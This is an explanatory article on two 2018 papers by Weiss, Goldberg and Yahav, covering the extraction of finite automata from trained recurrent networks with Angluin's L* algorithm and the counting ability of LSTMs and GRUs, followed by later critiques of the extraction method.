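# Automata extraction and counting in recurrent neural networks: two 2018 papers by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav

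## Recurrent networks as machines that recognise languages

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates its state, a vector of numbers that depends on everything read so far. RNNs were the standard tool for processing text for much of the 2010s. Training sets an RNN's many numerical parameters from examples, but it is hard to tell from them what rule the network has learned.

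Formal language theory offers one way to study that rule. A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, for example all strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's. Theorists have long classified languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them, and an RNN that accepts or rejects strings is such a machine. In 2018, Gail Weiss and Eran Yahav of the Technion and Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University published two papers comparing RNNs with other machines of this kind.

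In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav ask which finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, describes the behaviour of a given trained RNN. The preprint dates from November 2017, and the paper appeared at the 35th International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML 2018). In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, they ask which languages each common RNN architecture can recognise when it stores numbers with limited precision, as real hardware does. This six-page short paper appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in Melbourne in July 2018 (ACL 2018).

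If some RNNs can count without bound, extraction is limited, because no finite automaton can reproduce those networks exactly. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) concede this in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples*, the extended journal version of the ICML paper.

### Networks and finite automata

Both papers work with RNN-acceptors, which have two parts. The update function g takes the current state vector and a vector standing for the next symbol, and returns the next state, hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). The classifier f takes a state and returns "accept" or "reject". To classify a string, the network starts from a fixed initial state h₀, applies g once per symbol, and applies f to the final state. The strings it accepts make up its language, which may differ from the target language, the one its trainers intended.

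Weiss and colleagues observe that an RNN-acceptor is a deterministic automaton, because its starting state is fixed, each pair of state and symbol leads to exactly one next state, and each state either accepts or rejects. It may have infinitely many states, however, since they are points in a continuous space and the network need not return to a point it has already visited. For example, if a network's state is a single number, and its update adds 1 for every a and subtracts 1 for every b, then the strings a, aa, aaa and so on all lead to different states.

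A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has the same parts but only finitely many states. It consists of an alphabet, a set of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives one next state for each state and symbol. For example, a DFA with two states, Even and Odd, can recognise the language of strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's. It starts in Even, which is the accepting state. It switches state when it reads an a and stays in the same state when it reads a b. The memory it needs does not grow with the length of the string. On abba it passes through Odd, Odd, Odd and Even, and accepts.

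DFAs recognise exactly the regular languages. Many different DFAs can recognise the same language, but the minimal one has the fewest states, and no two of its states accept exactly the same continuations.

Many simple languages are not regular. The usual example is aⁿbⁿ, a block of a's followed by an equally long block of b's. Suppose a DFA with m states recognised it. At least two of the m + 1 strings a, aa, aaa, ..., aᵐ⁺¹, say aⁱ and aʲ, would lead to the same state. Since what the DFA does next depends only on its state and the remaining input, it would have to accept both aⁱbⁱ and aʲbⁱ or reject both, but only aⁱbⁱ is in the language.

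### Adding counters

A counter fixes this defect. In the ACL paper, Weiss and colleagues define a simplified version of the counter machines that Patrick Fischer, Albert Meyer and Arnold Rosenberg studied in 1968. It consists of a finite automaton and a fixed number k of integer counters, all starting at zero. For each input symbol, the machine adds 1 to each counter, subtracts 1, resets it to zero or leaves it unchanged. The symbol alone determines the operation for each counter. The next state depends on the current state, the symbol and which counters are zero. Acceptance depends on the final state and which counters are zero. The machine cannot distinguish a counter at 5 from one at 6, and it moves only when it reads a symbol.

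A machine with one counter and three states can recognise aⁿbⁿ. It starts in state A, stays there while it reads a's, and moves to state B at the first b. If it reads an a in state B, it moves to a rejecting state and stays there. Each a adds 1 to the counter and each b subtracts 1, and the machine accepts if it ends in B with the counter at zero. On aabb, the counter goes from 0 to 1, 2, 1 and back to 0, and the machine ends in B, so it accepts.

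| Symbol read | State | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | 0 |
| a | A | 1 |
| a | A | 2 |
| b | B | 1 |
| b | B | 0 |

The machine accepts the string. It rejects aab, which ends one row earlier, in state B with the counter at 1. The states enforce the order of the letters, and the counter compares the lengths of the blocks.

Two counters are enough to recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Each a adds one to the first counter, each b subtracts one from the first and adds one to the second, and each c subtracts one from the second. After the b's, the first counter holds the difference between the number of a's and b's, and the second holds the number of b's. Both counters end at zero only if the three blocks have equal length. The same method works for any number m of blocks, using m − 1 counters.

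Counter machines whose counters move by at most 1 per symbol cannot recognise palindromes. The ACL paper uses palindromes with a marked midpoint, in which a string of a's and b's is followed by an x and then the same string reversed. To check the second half, a machine must reach the x in a different configuration (state plus counter values) for every possible first half. After n symbols, each counter can hold only 2n + 1 different values, so a machine with |Q| states and k counters has at most |Q|(2n + 1)ᵏ configurations. This bound is polynomial in n, so for large enough n it is smaller than 2ⁿ, the number of first halves of length n.

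With 4 states and 2 counters, the bound is 4(2n + 1)². At n = 11 this allows 2,116 configurations, which is still enough for the 2,048 strings. At n = 12 there are at most 2,500 configurations for 4,096 strings, so two different strings w₁ and w₂ must share one. If x and the reverse of w₁ are appended to both, the machine must accept both or reject both, although only the string that began with w₁ is a palindrome. Adding counters only increases the length at which a collision becomes certain. With ten counters and the same 4 states, it is certain by n = 75. Letting the counter updates depend on the state as well as the symbol would not help, since the number of configurations stays the same.

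The languages that counter machines recognise do not line up with the levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which runs from regular languages through context-free and context-sensitive ones to all those a computer can enumerate. Counter machines recognise aⁿbⁿ, which is context-free, and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is context-sensitive but not context-free, yet they fail on palindromes, which are context-free. Recognising palindromes requires a stack, which returns symbols in the reverse of the order in which they were stored.

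### Turing completeness and what it assumes

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks are Turing complete, meaning that for any Turing machine, some recurrent network carries out the same computation. A Turing machine is the standard abstract model of a computer with an unlimited tape. The networks in their proof have rational weights and states, and each unit clips its output to the range from 0 to 1. A network of 1,058 units is enough for a universal machine, which can run any program.

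Their construction replaces the tape with two stacks, one for the symbols to the left of the reading head and one for those to the right, and encodes each stack as a number g between 0 and 1. In base 4, g has one digit for each stored symbol, starting from the top of the stack, with 1 standing for a stored 0 and 3 for a stored 1. An empty stack is encoded as 0. The network pushes a 0 by computing g/4 + 1/4 and a 1 by computing g/4 + 3/4, so pushing a 0 and then a 1 onto an empty stack gives 1/4 and then 13/16. It pops a symbol by multiplying g by 4 and subtracting the top digit, which here gives 4 × 13/16 − 3 = 1/4. Because the encoding never uses the digits 0 and 2, g is below 1/2 when a 0 is on top and at least 3/4 when a 1 is on top, so the network can read the top symbol without error using a clipped linear function.

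The proof needs infinite precision to match an unlimited tape. Every push shifts the existing digits two binary places to the right, so a number stored in 32 bits has room for at most sixteen pushes. Weiss and colleagues put the limit at roughly 15 zeros. In the ordinary 32-bit floating-point format, the limit comes a little sooner because only 24 of the bits carry significant digits. After twelve zeros, the stored number is so close to 1/3 that the thirteenth push rounds back to the same value. Some practical networks use far fewer than 32 bits, down to 4-bit weights.

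The proof also assumes unbounded computation time. Siegelmann and Sontag's network first loads the whole input into its state and then keeps computing for as long as the Turing machine would. RNNs in language processing instead make one update per symbol, and a classifier then reads the state in a constant number of steps. A machine with just two counters also has full Turing power if it can keep computing after the input ends.

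In the slides for their ACL talk, Weiss and colleagues call both assumptions "unreasonable". The theorem remains valid, but they question its relevance. They add in the paper that training by gradient descent is unlikely to find such finely balanced weights, even where they exist. So they study networks that stop when the input stops and whose states have finite precision. All the usual kinds of RNN can still imitate any DFA under these conditions, but whether they can also count depends on the architecture. In the ACL paper, they argue that the LSTM can count and the GRU cannot, although practitioners often treat the two as interchangeable.

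### Extraction before 2018

Researchers have tried to extract DFAs from trained networks for almost as long as RNNs have existed. In 1989 Axel Cleeremans and colleagues found that the states of a small network trained on a regular language form clusters resembling the states of an automaton for that language. Most later methods build on this observation. They divide the continuous state space into regions, treat each region as one DFA state, and record which region each symbol leads to.

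Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the output range of each unit into q equal intervals, which gives a regular grid of qᴺ boxes for N units. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), with q = 2 and a cut at one half, the state (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) falls into the box (1, 0, 0). The algorithm explores from the initial state, trying every symbol in turn. Each symbol adds a transition to the DFA, along with a new state if it leads to a new box. The exploration ends when every state has a transition for every symbol, and a standard procedure then merges equivalent states into a minimal DFA.

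Omlin and Giles illustrate this with a two-unit network and q = 3, which makes nine boxes. The search reaches six of them, and the resulting DFA accepts exactly the strings without three 0s in a row.

The procedure's main risk comes from using one state vector to represent each box. The algorithm computes all of a box's outgoing transitions from the first vector to arrive there. This is safe if nearby vectors lead to similar behaviour on later input. If a box contains two vectors that the network treats differently, the DFA copies the behaviour of whichever came first, and the procedure does not detect the error.

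A finer grid reduces that danger but has many more boxes. Omlin and Giles worked with networks of eight units, for which the coarsest possible grid, q = 2, has 256 boxes. For a state of 50 numbers, small by the standards of 2018, the same setting gives 2⁵⁰ boxes, about a thousand trillion. The search visits only boxes that the network reaches, which made the method workable on small networks. But in a large space, states that mean the same thing can easily fall on different sides of a boundary, and each box they fall into becomes a separate DFA state until the final minimisation.

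Clustering avoids the grid by grouping the state vectors themselves. The common version, described in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018), runs the network on a set of strings, collects the state vector after every symbol, and uses the k-means algorithm to sort these vectors into k groups around k centres. Each group becomes a DFA state, so the DFA has at most k states, however long the vectors are. However, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the same symbol often leads from one cluster into two different ones, which a deterministic automaton does not allow. The method also relies heavily on the assumption that network states with the same meaning lie close together. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) remarked that nobody had yet tested this assumption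 thoroughly on modern architectures.

Weiss and colleagues criticise the grid and clustering methods for fixing the division of the state space before extraction begins. If the q or k chosen in advance groups together states that the network distinguishes, the procedure cannot detect this and separate them. The usual remedy was to run the extraction with several values and choose the best result by a rule of thumb. Omlin and Giles tried q from 2 to 10 and preferred the smallest DFA that classified the whole training set correctly. The ICML method starts with the entire state space as a single region. It divides the space only when comparison with a candidate automaton, supplied by Dana Angluin's learning algorithm L*, reveals a mistake in the current division.

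## How queries and counterexamples yield an automaton

### Learning from a teacher

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an unknown regular language from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether a given string belongs to the language. For an equivalence query, the teacher says whether a complete automaton proposed by the algorithm is correct and, if it is not, returns a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton classifies wrongly. Membership queries alone can never identify the language, according to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers.

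L* keeps the answers in a table. Each row stands for a prefix, each column stands for a suffix, and each cell shows whether the language contains the prefix followed by the suffix. If two prefixes have different rows, they must lead to different states, because some suffix completes one of them to a string in the language but not the other. L* treats prefixes with equal rows as leading to the same state until a new suffix separates them.

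Some of the prefixes name states, and the others extend one of these by a single symbol. The table is closed when the row of every extension matches the row of some state. L* can then build an automaton from the table. From a given state, each symbol leads to the state whose row matches that of the given state's prefix extended by the symbol. L* submits this automaton as its hypothesis in an equivalence query.

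An example is the language of strings over {a, b} in which the number of a's is divisible by 3. L* starts with the empty string, ε, as its only state and only suffix. Membership queries show that ε and b are in the language and a is not. The row for a differs from the row for ε, so L* adds a as a second state. The extensions aa and ab are also outside the language, so their rows match the row for a, and the table is closed. The first hypothesis therefore has two states and accepts exactly the strings that contain no a.

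The shortest counterexample is aaa. To find the mistake, L* replaces longer and longer prefixes of this string with the name of the state that the hypothesis reaches after reading them, and checks whether the result is still in the language. After one a, the hypothesis is in state a with aa left to read, and a followed by aa is in the language. After two a's, it is still in state a with one a left to read, but a followed by a is not in the language. So aa and a should not share a state, because adding the suffix a to aa gives a string in the language, while adding it to a does not. L* adds this suffix as a new column.

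| Prefix | Followed by ε | Followed by a | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | no | ε |
| a | no | no | a |
| aa | no | yes | aa |
| b | yes | no | ε |
| ab | no | no | a |
| aaa | yes | no | ε |
| aab | no | yes | aa |

The row of aa now differs from those of ε and a, so aa becomes the third state. The table is closed again, and the new hypothesis is correct. Each a moves the automaton to the next of three states in a cycle, and each b leaves the state unchanged. The fourteen cells required membership queries for only eleven different strings.

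The University of Oxford's lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* show that, for a counterexample of length n, a binary search finds the new suffix with about log n membership queries. Angluin's original version instead adds all the counterexample's prefixes to the table as rows, according to Muškardin's *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024). In the Oxford version, every counterexample adds at least one state, so L* needs at most m equivalence queries if the minimal DFA has m states. Filling the table takes at most m²(1 + |Σ|) membership queries, where |Σ| is the size of the alphabet, which gives a bound of 27 for the example.

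These bounds hold only for regular languages. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, states the underlying result, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two strings are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always gives the same classification, and a language is regular exactly when all strings fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The example has three classes, one for each remainder. For aⁿbⁿ, the strings a, aa, aaa and so on all belong to different classes, so L* would never stop adding states.

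### The network as teacher

Weiss and colleagues use a trained RNN-acceptor as the teacher, so L* learns the network's own language, including any mistakes the network makes on the target language. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the string through the network and reading the classifier's output.

Equivalence queries are much harder, because the network may have infinitely many states and nobody has a finite description of them to compare with the hypothesis. Testing random strings may take a long time to find a counterexample if the hypothesis and the network agree on nearly all strings. Weiss and colleagues instead compare the hypothesis with an abstraction of the network, a DFA whose states are regions of the network's state space. They build this abstraction with Omlin and Giles's exploration procedure, but without a fixed grid.

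The abstraction, like the hypothesis, may not match the network. If the two classify a string differently, at least one of them is wrong, and running the string through the network shows which. If the hypothesis is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample for L*. Otherwise, the algorithm refines the abstraction.

The check starts with one region that covers the whole state space. It explores the network and the hypothesis in parallel from their initial states, one symbol at a time, and pairs each region with the hypothesis state reached by the same string. It does not extend a string that leads to a region it has already explored.

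The pairing works because L* always proposes a minimal DFA. If the abstraction is equivalent to this hypothesis, each region corresponds to exactly one hypothesis state. Several regions may share a state, because the abstraction need not be minimal. Either of two kinds of conflict shows that the abstraction and the hypothesis are not equivalent.

In a classification conflict, the network and the hypothesis classify the current string differently: one accepts it and the other rejects it. The check then returns the string to L* as a counterexample.

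In a clustering conflict, two strings w₁ and w₂ lead to the same region but to different hypothesis states. Because the hypothesis is minimal, a parallel search from those two states finds a separating suffix s, for which the hypothesis accepts only one of w₁s and w₂s. The abstraction is in the same state after w₁ and w₂, so it must classify w₁s and w₂s alike. The check therefore runs w₁s and w₂s through the network. If the network and the hypothesis disagree on either string, that string is a counterexample. If they agree on both, the region contains two network states that behave differently, and the check splits the region.

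In practice, the check tries the suffix after every string that has reached the region so far, and it splits the region only if none of them yields a counterexample. If it finds several counterexamples, it returns the shortest, because Weiss and colleagues found that long ones often made the automaton much larger without helping it generalise.

To split a region, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav train a support vector machine (SVM) to separate the state vector that caused the conflict from those that reached the region earlier. An SVM is a classifier that places the boundary between two groups of points with the widest possible margin. Its Gaussian kernel allows curved boundaries here. Only the region in conflict changes, so each split adds exactly one region, however long the state vectors are. The SVMs form a decision tree whose leaves are the current regions. If an SVM fails to separate the new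 vector from all the earlier ones, a later conflict can trigger another split.

### The example continued

Suppose a network has learned the divisible-by-3 language perfectly, and L* submits its two-state hypothesis. There is only one region, so the network is in the same region after ε and after a, but the hypothesis is in two different states, which is a clustering conflict. One of these states accepts and the other rejects, so the suffix ε separates them. The network also accepts ε and rejects a, so the hypothesis is right about both strings, and the check splits the region.

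With one point on each side, the SVM's boundary runs halfway between them, and every other state vector belongs to the region of the nearer point. If reading the letter b barely moves the network's state, b falls in the region of ε and ab in the region of a. The result then depends on which region aa falls in.

If the vector after aa is nearer to the one after a, the check accepts the wrong automaton. Both a and aa lead to the rejecting state of the hypothesis, so there is no conflict. The search has already explored the region of a, so it stops at aa and never tries aaa. This could easily happen, since the network rejects both strings and may well give them similar vectors.

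If the vector after aa is nearer to the one after ε, a second clustering conflict occurs, because the hypothesis accepts ε and rejects aa. The network does the same, so the check splits the region again and gives aa its own region. The search then continues past aa to aaa, which the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. L* receives this counterexample and adds the third state as described above.

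The regions carry over to the next equivalence query. The strings ε, a and aa now each have their own region and hypothesis state. If aaa leads back to the region of ε, the check finds no further conflict and accepts the correct automaton.

### Two safeguards against stopping early

The check can accept a wrong automaton because the hypothesis and the abstraction both start out very coarse. Early on, they reflect only how the network classifies very short strings, so they may agree simply because neither yet reflects longer ones. Weiss and colleagues added two safeguards, and the experiments show that the method needs safeguards of this kind.

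One way to prevent the extraction from ending with a single state is to supply a string that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and to test both at every equivalence query. For instance, one of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's networks recognises simple email addresses over a 38-letter alphabet. It rejects the empty string and every single character, so the first hypothesis has only one state, which is rejecting. A clustering conflict requires two hypothesis states, so none can occur, and the search ends after strings of length 1. Testing the accepted string 0@m.com provides a counterexample to this hypothesis, so the extraction continues.

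In the divisible-by-3 example, two such samples may not help, because the wrong two-state automaton correctly classifies both the shortest accepted string, ε, and the shortest rejected one, a. For small regular languages, the extended journal version by Weiss and colleagues instead tests 100 random strings, with lengths from 0 to 10, before accepting an automaton. About 21% of such strings contain a nonzero number of a's divisible by 3, and the two-state automaton misclassifies all of these. The chance that none of the 100 strings is of this kind is less than one in a billion.

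A counterexample found this way also helps to correct the abstraction. Suppose the counterexample is aaa, while a and aa still share a region. L* now builds a hypothesis with three states, and the next check finds that a and aa lead to different states. Both states reject, so the empty suffix ε does not separate them, but the suffix a does. The network rejects aa and accepts aaa, as the hypothesis predicts, so the check splits the region that a and aa share.

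The other safeguard is a much more aggressive first split. The check compares the new state vector with the average of the earlier ones and picks the d dimensions in which they differ most. It then cuts the whole state space at the midpoint of each gap, instead of training an SVM. For example, if the value in one dimension is 0.9 after ε and −0.7 after a, the cut is at 0.1. The experiments use d = 10, which gives up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions, far fewer than Omlin and Giles's grid would give for the same networks.

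After this split, a and aa share a region only if they fall on the same side of all ten cuts. That makes a premature stop less likely but does not rule it out. The method picks the dimensions that best separate ε from a, and these may mainly reflect whether the network accepts or rejects. Weiss and colleagues suggest increasing d if an extraction seems to have stopped too soon.

### What the method guarantees

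Every counterexample is real, because the check runs it through the network before returning it. Weiss and colleagues conclude from this that each state of the extracted automaton, and each split of the state space, results from the network's behaviour on actual input strings. Grid and clustering methods don't guarantee this.

The extracted automaton never has more states than the smallest DFA for the network's language, though it may have fewer. The rows of any two of its states differ in at least one of the network's answers, so any DFA for that language must also keep them apart. If a network has learned the divisible-by-3 language perfectly, the method may mistakenly return an automaton with two states, but it cannot return one with four. If a network makes errors, however, the automaton may need many extra states to reproduce them.

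The method does not guarantee that an accepted automaton is equivalent to the network. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such a guarantee to future work. Like Omlin and Giles's procedure, the search follows only the first state vector to reach each region, so it can miss differences within a region. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that such errors occur in practice. They treated the network as a black box, used the learned automaton to choose test strings, and found counterexamples to automata that other extraction techniques had learned.

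In 2018, Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine proposed an alternative that answers equivalence queries with random samples alone. With enough samples, this gives a statistical guarantee that the automaton and the network probably disagree on only a small share of strings drawn in the same way. The guarantee is weak for strings that such sampling rarely produces.

The extraction may also not finish. If the network's language is not regular, L* can keep adding states, and even for a regular language the automaton may become too large. Weiss and colleagues report that it can exceed 30,000 states for some networks. They therefore set a limit on time or size and return the last hypothesis when it is reached. They prefer this to the last abstraction, which is often less accurate. This is probably because the abstraction is based only on the immediate classification and transitions of each region, whereas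 the hypothesis has to fit the network's answers for every suffix in the table.

### How hard is an exact comparison?

The ICML paper describes exact equivalence checking as "likely to be intractable" but does not prove it. Most of the relevant hardness results concern networks that assign each string a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it.

*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of such networks, whether they give every string the same weight. The proof uses a network that simulates a Turing machine and whose weights change if the machine halts. An algorithm for comparing networks would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. But for two deterministic weighted automata, an algorithm can answer the same question in time proportional to the cube of their total number of states.

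*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) extended this result to comparing a network with an automaton. Its networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and store rational numbers with unlimited precision. The automaton in the proof has a single state and gives the string aⁿ the weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The network gives the same weights as long as the Turing machine it simulates has not halted, so the two are equivalent exactly when the machine never halts. If the comparison covers only strings up to a given length, the problem is decidable but EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time.

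Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open the case closest to an RNN-acceptor, in which a DFA is compared with a network that accepts the strings whose weight reaches a threshold. But their construction appears to cover RNN-acceptors with ReLU units and unlimited precision. If the classifier accepts once the simulated machine has halted, the network rejects every string exactly when the machine never halts. No algorithm can therefore decide whether the network is equivalent to a one-state DFA that rejects everything.

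This undecidability does not apply to networks on real hardware. A network whose state consists of 50 numbers of 32 bits each has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states. In principle, it can therefore be compared exactly with a DFA, although searching through all the states is infeasible.

Marzouk and de la Higuera also prove a hardness result that they argue extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision. It concerns a network and a probabilistic automaton that each define a probability distribution over strings. Deciding whether their probabilities differ by more than a given amount on some string up to a given length is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. However, the network in the proof gives each string a probability that depends only on its length. The problem is hard because of the automaton, which encodes a logical formula and can have several transitions for the same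 state and symbol. A DFA has only one transition for each state and symbol, so the proof does not show that comparing a DFA with a finite-precision LSTM or GRU acceptor is hard.

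## What the extracted automata showed about trained networks

### Small regular languages

In most of their ICML experiments, Weiss and colleagues trained networks on languages with a small known DFA, so they could compare the extracted automaton with the correct one. They used GRUs and LSTMs, two common kinds of RNN whose gates control what the state keeps and overwrites. They kept only networks that classified their whole training set correctly and scored at least 99.9% on other random strings. The results therefore show how well extraction works on networks that have learned their task.

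The easiest targets were the seven Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark from 1982. They define languages over 0 and 1, such as strings that never contain 000, or strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. An automaton with at most five states can recognize each one. Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU on each language, and the method extracted the exact target automaton from every network in under two seconds.

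Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav then generated random ten-state DFAs over three letters and trained nine GRUs on them, with a limit of 30 seconds per extraction. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and one had 155. On average, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of random strings, even at length 1,000. The paper says that most runs reached equivalence before the limit, but its table shows that six of the nine ran out of time, with little loss of accuracy.

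The appendix covers extractions from 54 networks, half of them LSTMs, and 36 of the 54 produced exactly the target automaton. In one failure, the method stopped too early and accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM trained on a five-state language. Average agreement between automaton and network was about 93% for the group of three networks that included this LSTM, so if the other two extractions were nearly perfect, the two-state automaton agreed with its network only about 80% of the time.

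The extended version repeats the experiment with 30 random DFAs and 180 networks. Where the networks had learned their languages perfectly, the extracted automata agreed with them on every sample. Weaker networks gave larger automata, so an unexpectedly large automaton is a sign that the network has learned something more complicated than its target. For ten-state languages, automata extracted from LSTMs with 500 units per layer had 10 states on average. LSTMs with 50 units per layer reached only 91% accuracy on the target, and their automata had 68 states on average and agreed with the networks on about 90% of strings.

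### How much the abstraction contributes

In the ICML paper, Weiss and colleagues dismissed Omlin and Giles's grid method as impractical because it never produced a complete DFA within 1,000 seconds, even with only two intervals per unit. In the extended version, they report that it finished within 500 seconds on several groups of smaller networks and that its automata were fully accurate. The new training procedure, which trained the networks to classify every prefix of a string, may have helped by producing tidier states. For LSTMs with 50 units and five-state, three-letter languages, the grid method still took about 100 seconds and produced some 17,000 states, many of which minimisation would probably merge. The query-based method took 7 seconds and produced 11 states. For the largest networks and ten-state languages, the unfinished grid automata could not process a single sampled string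 of length 50.

Clustering did better than the ICML paper suggested. Weiss and colleagues ran k-means with up to 31 clusters on the same 180 networks and kept the best automaton for each. For GRUs trained on five-state languages, these automata agreed with the networks on 99 to 100% of strings, as good as the new method. For LSTMs trained on five-state languages, agreement ranged from 79 to 98%, and it fell to about 66% for small LSTMs on ten-state languages. Weiss and colleagues call the difference between the architectures "curious" but do not explain it.

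Random sampling is enough for easy languages such as the seven Tomita grammars. L* recovered all seven when the teacher answered each equivalence query with up to 1,000 random strings. This took about ten seconds per grammar, compared with less than one second using the abstraction.

Weiss and colleagues also tested their method without its two safeguards, the random test strings and the aggressive first split. Agreement with the networks fell to between 54% and 75%, and in most groups the method nearly always accepted its first hypothesis. Refining regions one at a time therefore does little on these languages unless something else starts the process. The experiment removed both safeguards at once, so it does not show which matters more.

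### Balanced parentheses

The abstraction is useful when counterexamples are rare. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on strings of letters and balanced parentheses. This language is not regular, so a DFA can only match it up to some depth of nesting. Each training set had about 44,700 strings, nested up to 11 deep. They then ran L* on each network for 400 seconds, once with the abstraction and once with a sampler that tried up to 1,000 random strings of each length.

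| Network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement on training set | Nesting depth reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Abstraction | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |

With the abstraction, L* learned one more level of nesting from nearly every counterexample, and each counterexample took at most 14 seconds to find. The sampler took 33 seconds to find its first nested string for the GRU and found no others. Of the 614,656 strings of length 4 over the 28-symbol alphabet, only (()) is both balanced and nested. The agreement figures understate the gap between the two methods, because an automaton that handles only two levels still classifies all the shallow strings and most of the unbalanced ones correctly.

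Uniform sampling is a weak baseline, though, and the extended version includes a stronger one. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU to predict the next symbol in strings with three kinds of brackets. They counted a string as accepted if the network gave every symbol, and the end of the string, at least a threshold probability. The stronger baseline samples test strings from the network itself, and these are often well nested. The first one refuted L*'s hypothesis in under a second, but it was 57 symbols long, and L* spent the rest of its 400 seconds processing it. When Weiss and colleagues capped the samples at 10 symbols, L* produced 23 hypotheses, but the last one accepted some badly matched strings that the network rejects. With the abstraction, L* produced a clean approximation after 128 seconds, though it then encountered the network's own mistakes.

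From an LSTM trained only on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, the method also extracted automata that were correct up to n = 20 before time ran out. Each automaton covers a bounded part of the language, so the extraction cannot show whether the network counts or has merely learned many separate cases.

### Errors that the test sets missed

Near the end of the run on the GRU trained to recognize balanced parentheses, the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepts, although the network had classified its whole training set correctly. The next hypothesis automaton no longer resembled one that recognizes balanced parentheses up to a fixed nesting depth.

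The clearest case is Weiss and colleagues' email network, an LSTM that scored 100% on its 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within five seconds, extraction showed that it accepts 25.net, which has no @ sign. Of the seven counterexamples the method generated, the network misclassified three (25.net, 2hs.net and 5x.nem). On the other four, the network was right and the hypothesis was wrong. A random sampler found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start, and k-means returned an automaton that rejects every string.

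The perfect test score is less surprising given how the test set was made. Weiss and colleagues generated valid addresses with a program and made invalid ones by altering up to nine characters of a valid one. The test strings came from the same source as the training strings, so neither set was likely to include a string as short as 25.net. The extended version adds random strings to the negative examples, but these would almost never end in .net. Its printed pattern for addresses requires a letter at the start, which would exclude 0@m.com, a string the paper lists as valid, but 25.net is invalid either way.

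The extraction failed to describe the email network accurately. After 178 seconds L* produced an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and the next refinement timed out. Extraction worked better on a GRU trained on simple lists in JSON format. This network also had perfect scores but accepted lists that never close, such as "[S,". Its automaton grew to 441 states and agreed with the network on all the sampled strings, but an automaton that large is hard to read.

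More extraction time does not help much with poorly trained networks. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues trained 40 networks on languages with ten states and ten letters, and the networks reached only 74 to 79% accuracy. Raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds improved the automata's agreement with the networks by three to six percentage points, while the automata grew from a little over 100 states to around 800. The equivalence check took less than 1.5 seconds on average, and nearly all the time went into filling L*'s table, so a faster learning algorithm might help. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) used L* alongside an alternative called KV, which needs n rounds to learn an n-state DFA and therefore produces many intermediate hypotheses. This makes it easier to stop early when a network's language is not regular.

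### Counterexamples that the method misses

These errors also cast doubt on the successes. When an extraction ends on the target automaton, the network may have learned the language perfectly, or the search may have stopped before reaching the network's mistakes. One of the ICML experiments nearly stopped too soon. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order among letters. L* proposed the exact target automaton after 9.5 seconds. The check took another 85 seconds to find that the network accepts aca11, which lacks the digits 2 to 5.

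Edi Muškardin and his co-authors argue that the 2018 method often stops too soon. Their black-box tests are a form of conformance testing, a technique from software engineering. In the variant they mainly used, a test string leads to a chosen state of the hypothesis, continues at random, and ends with a suffix that distinguishes between states. The tests therefore cover every part of the hypothesis, including states that random strings rarely reach.

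On a network trained on the third Tomita grammar, the 2018 method returned the correct five-state automaton. In the thesis, Muškardin reports that conformance testing then found strings that the network and this automaton classify differently. The next two hypotheses had 60 and 350 states. In a sample run from the accompanying code, *Extracting FSM From RNNs*, the automaton extracted from a GRU trained on the second Tomita grammar had 3 states with the 2018 method, 8 with random sampling and 26 with conformance testing. The correct automaton for that grammar has three states, so the 2018 method had again returned the language that the network was supposed to learn and missed the network's errors.

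These cases confirm that an accepted automaton may differ from the network, but they are weaker evidence that it is a poor approximation. Muškardin measures accuracy by the number of states, reasoning that every counterexample adds some. But correcting a few rare errors can add hundreds of states while hardly changing how often the automaton and the network agree. Which automaton is better depends on whether the user wants a readable summary or a full list of faults.

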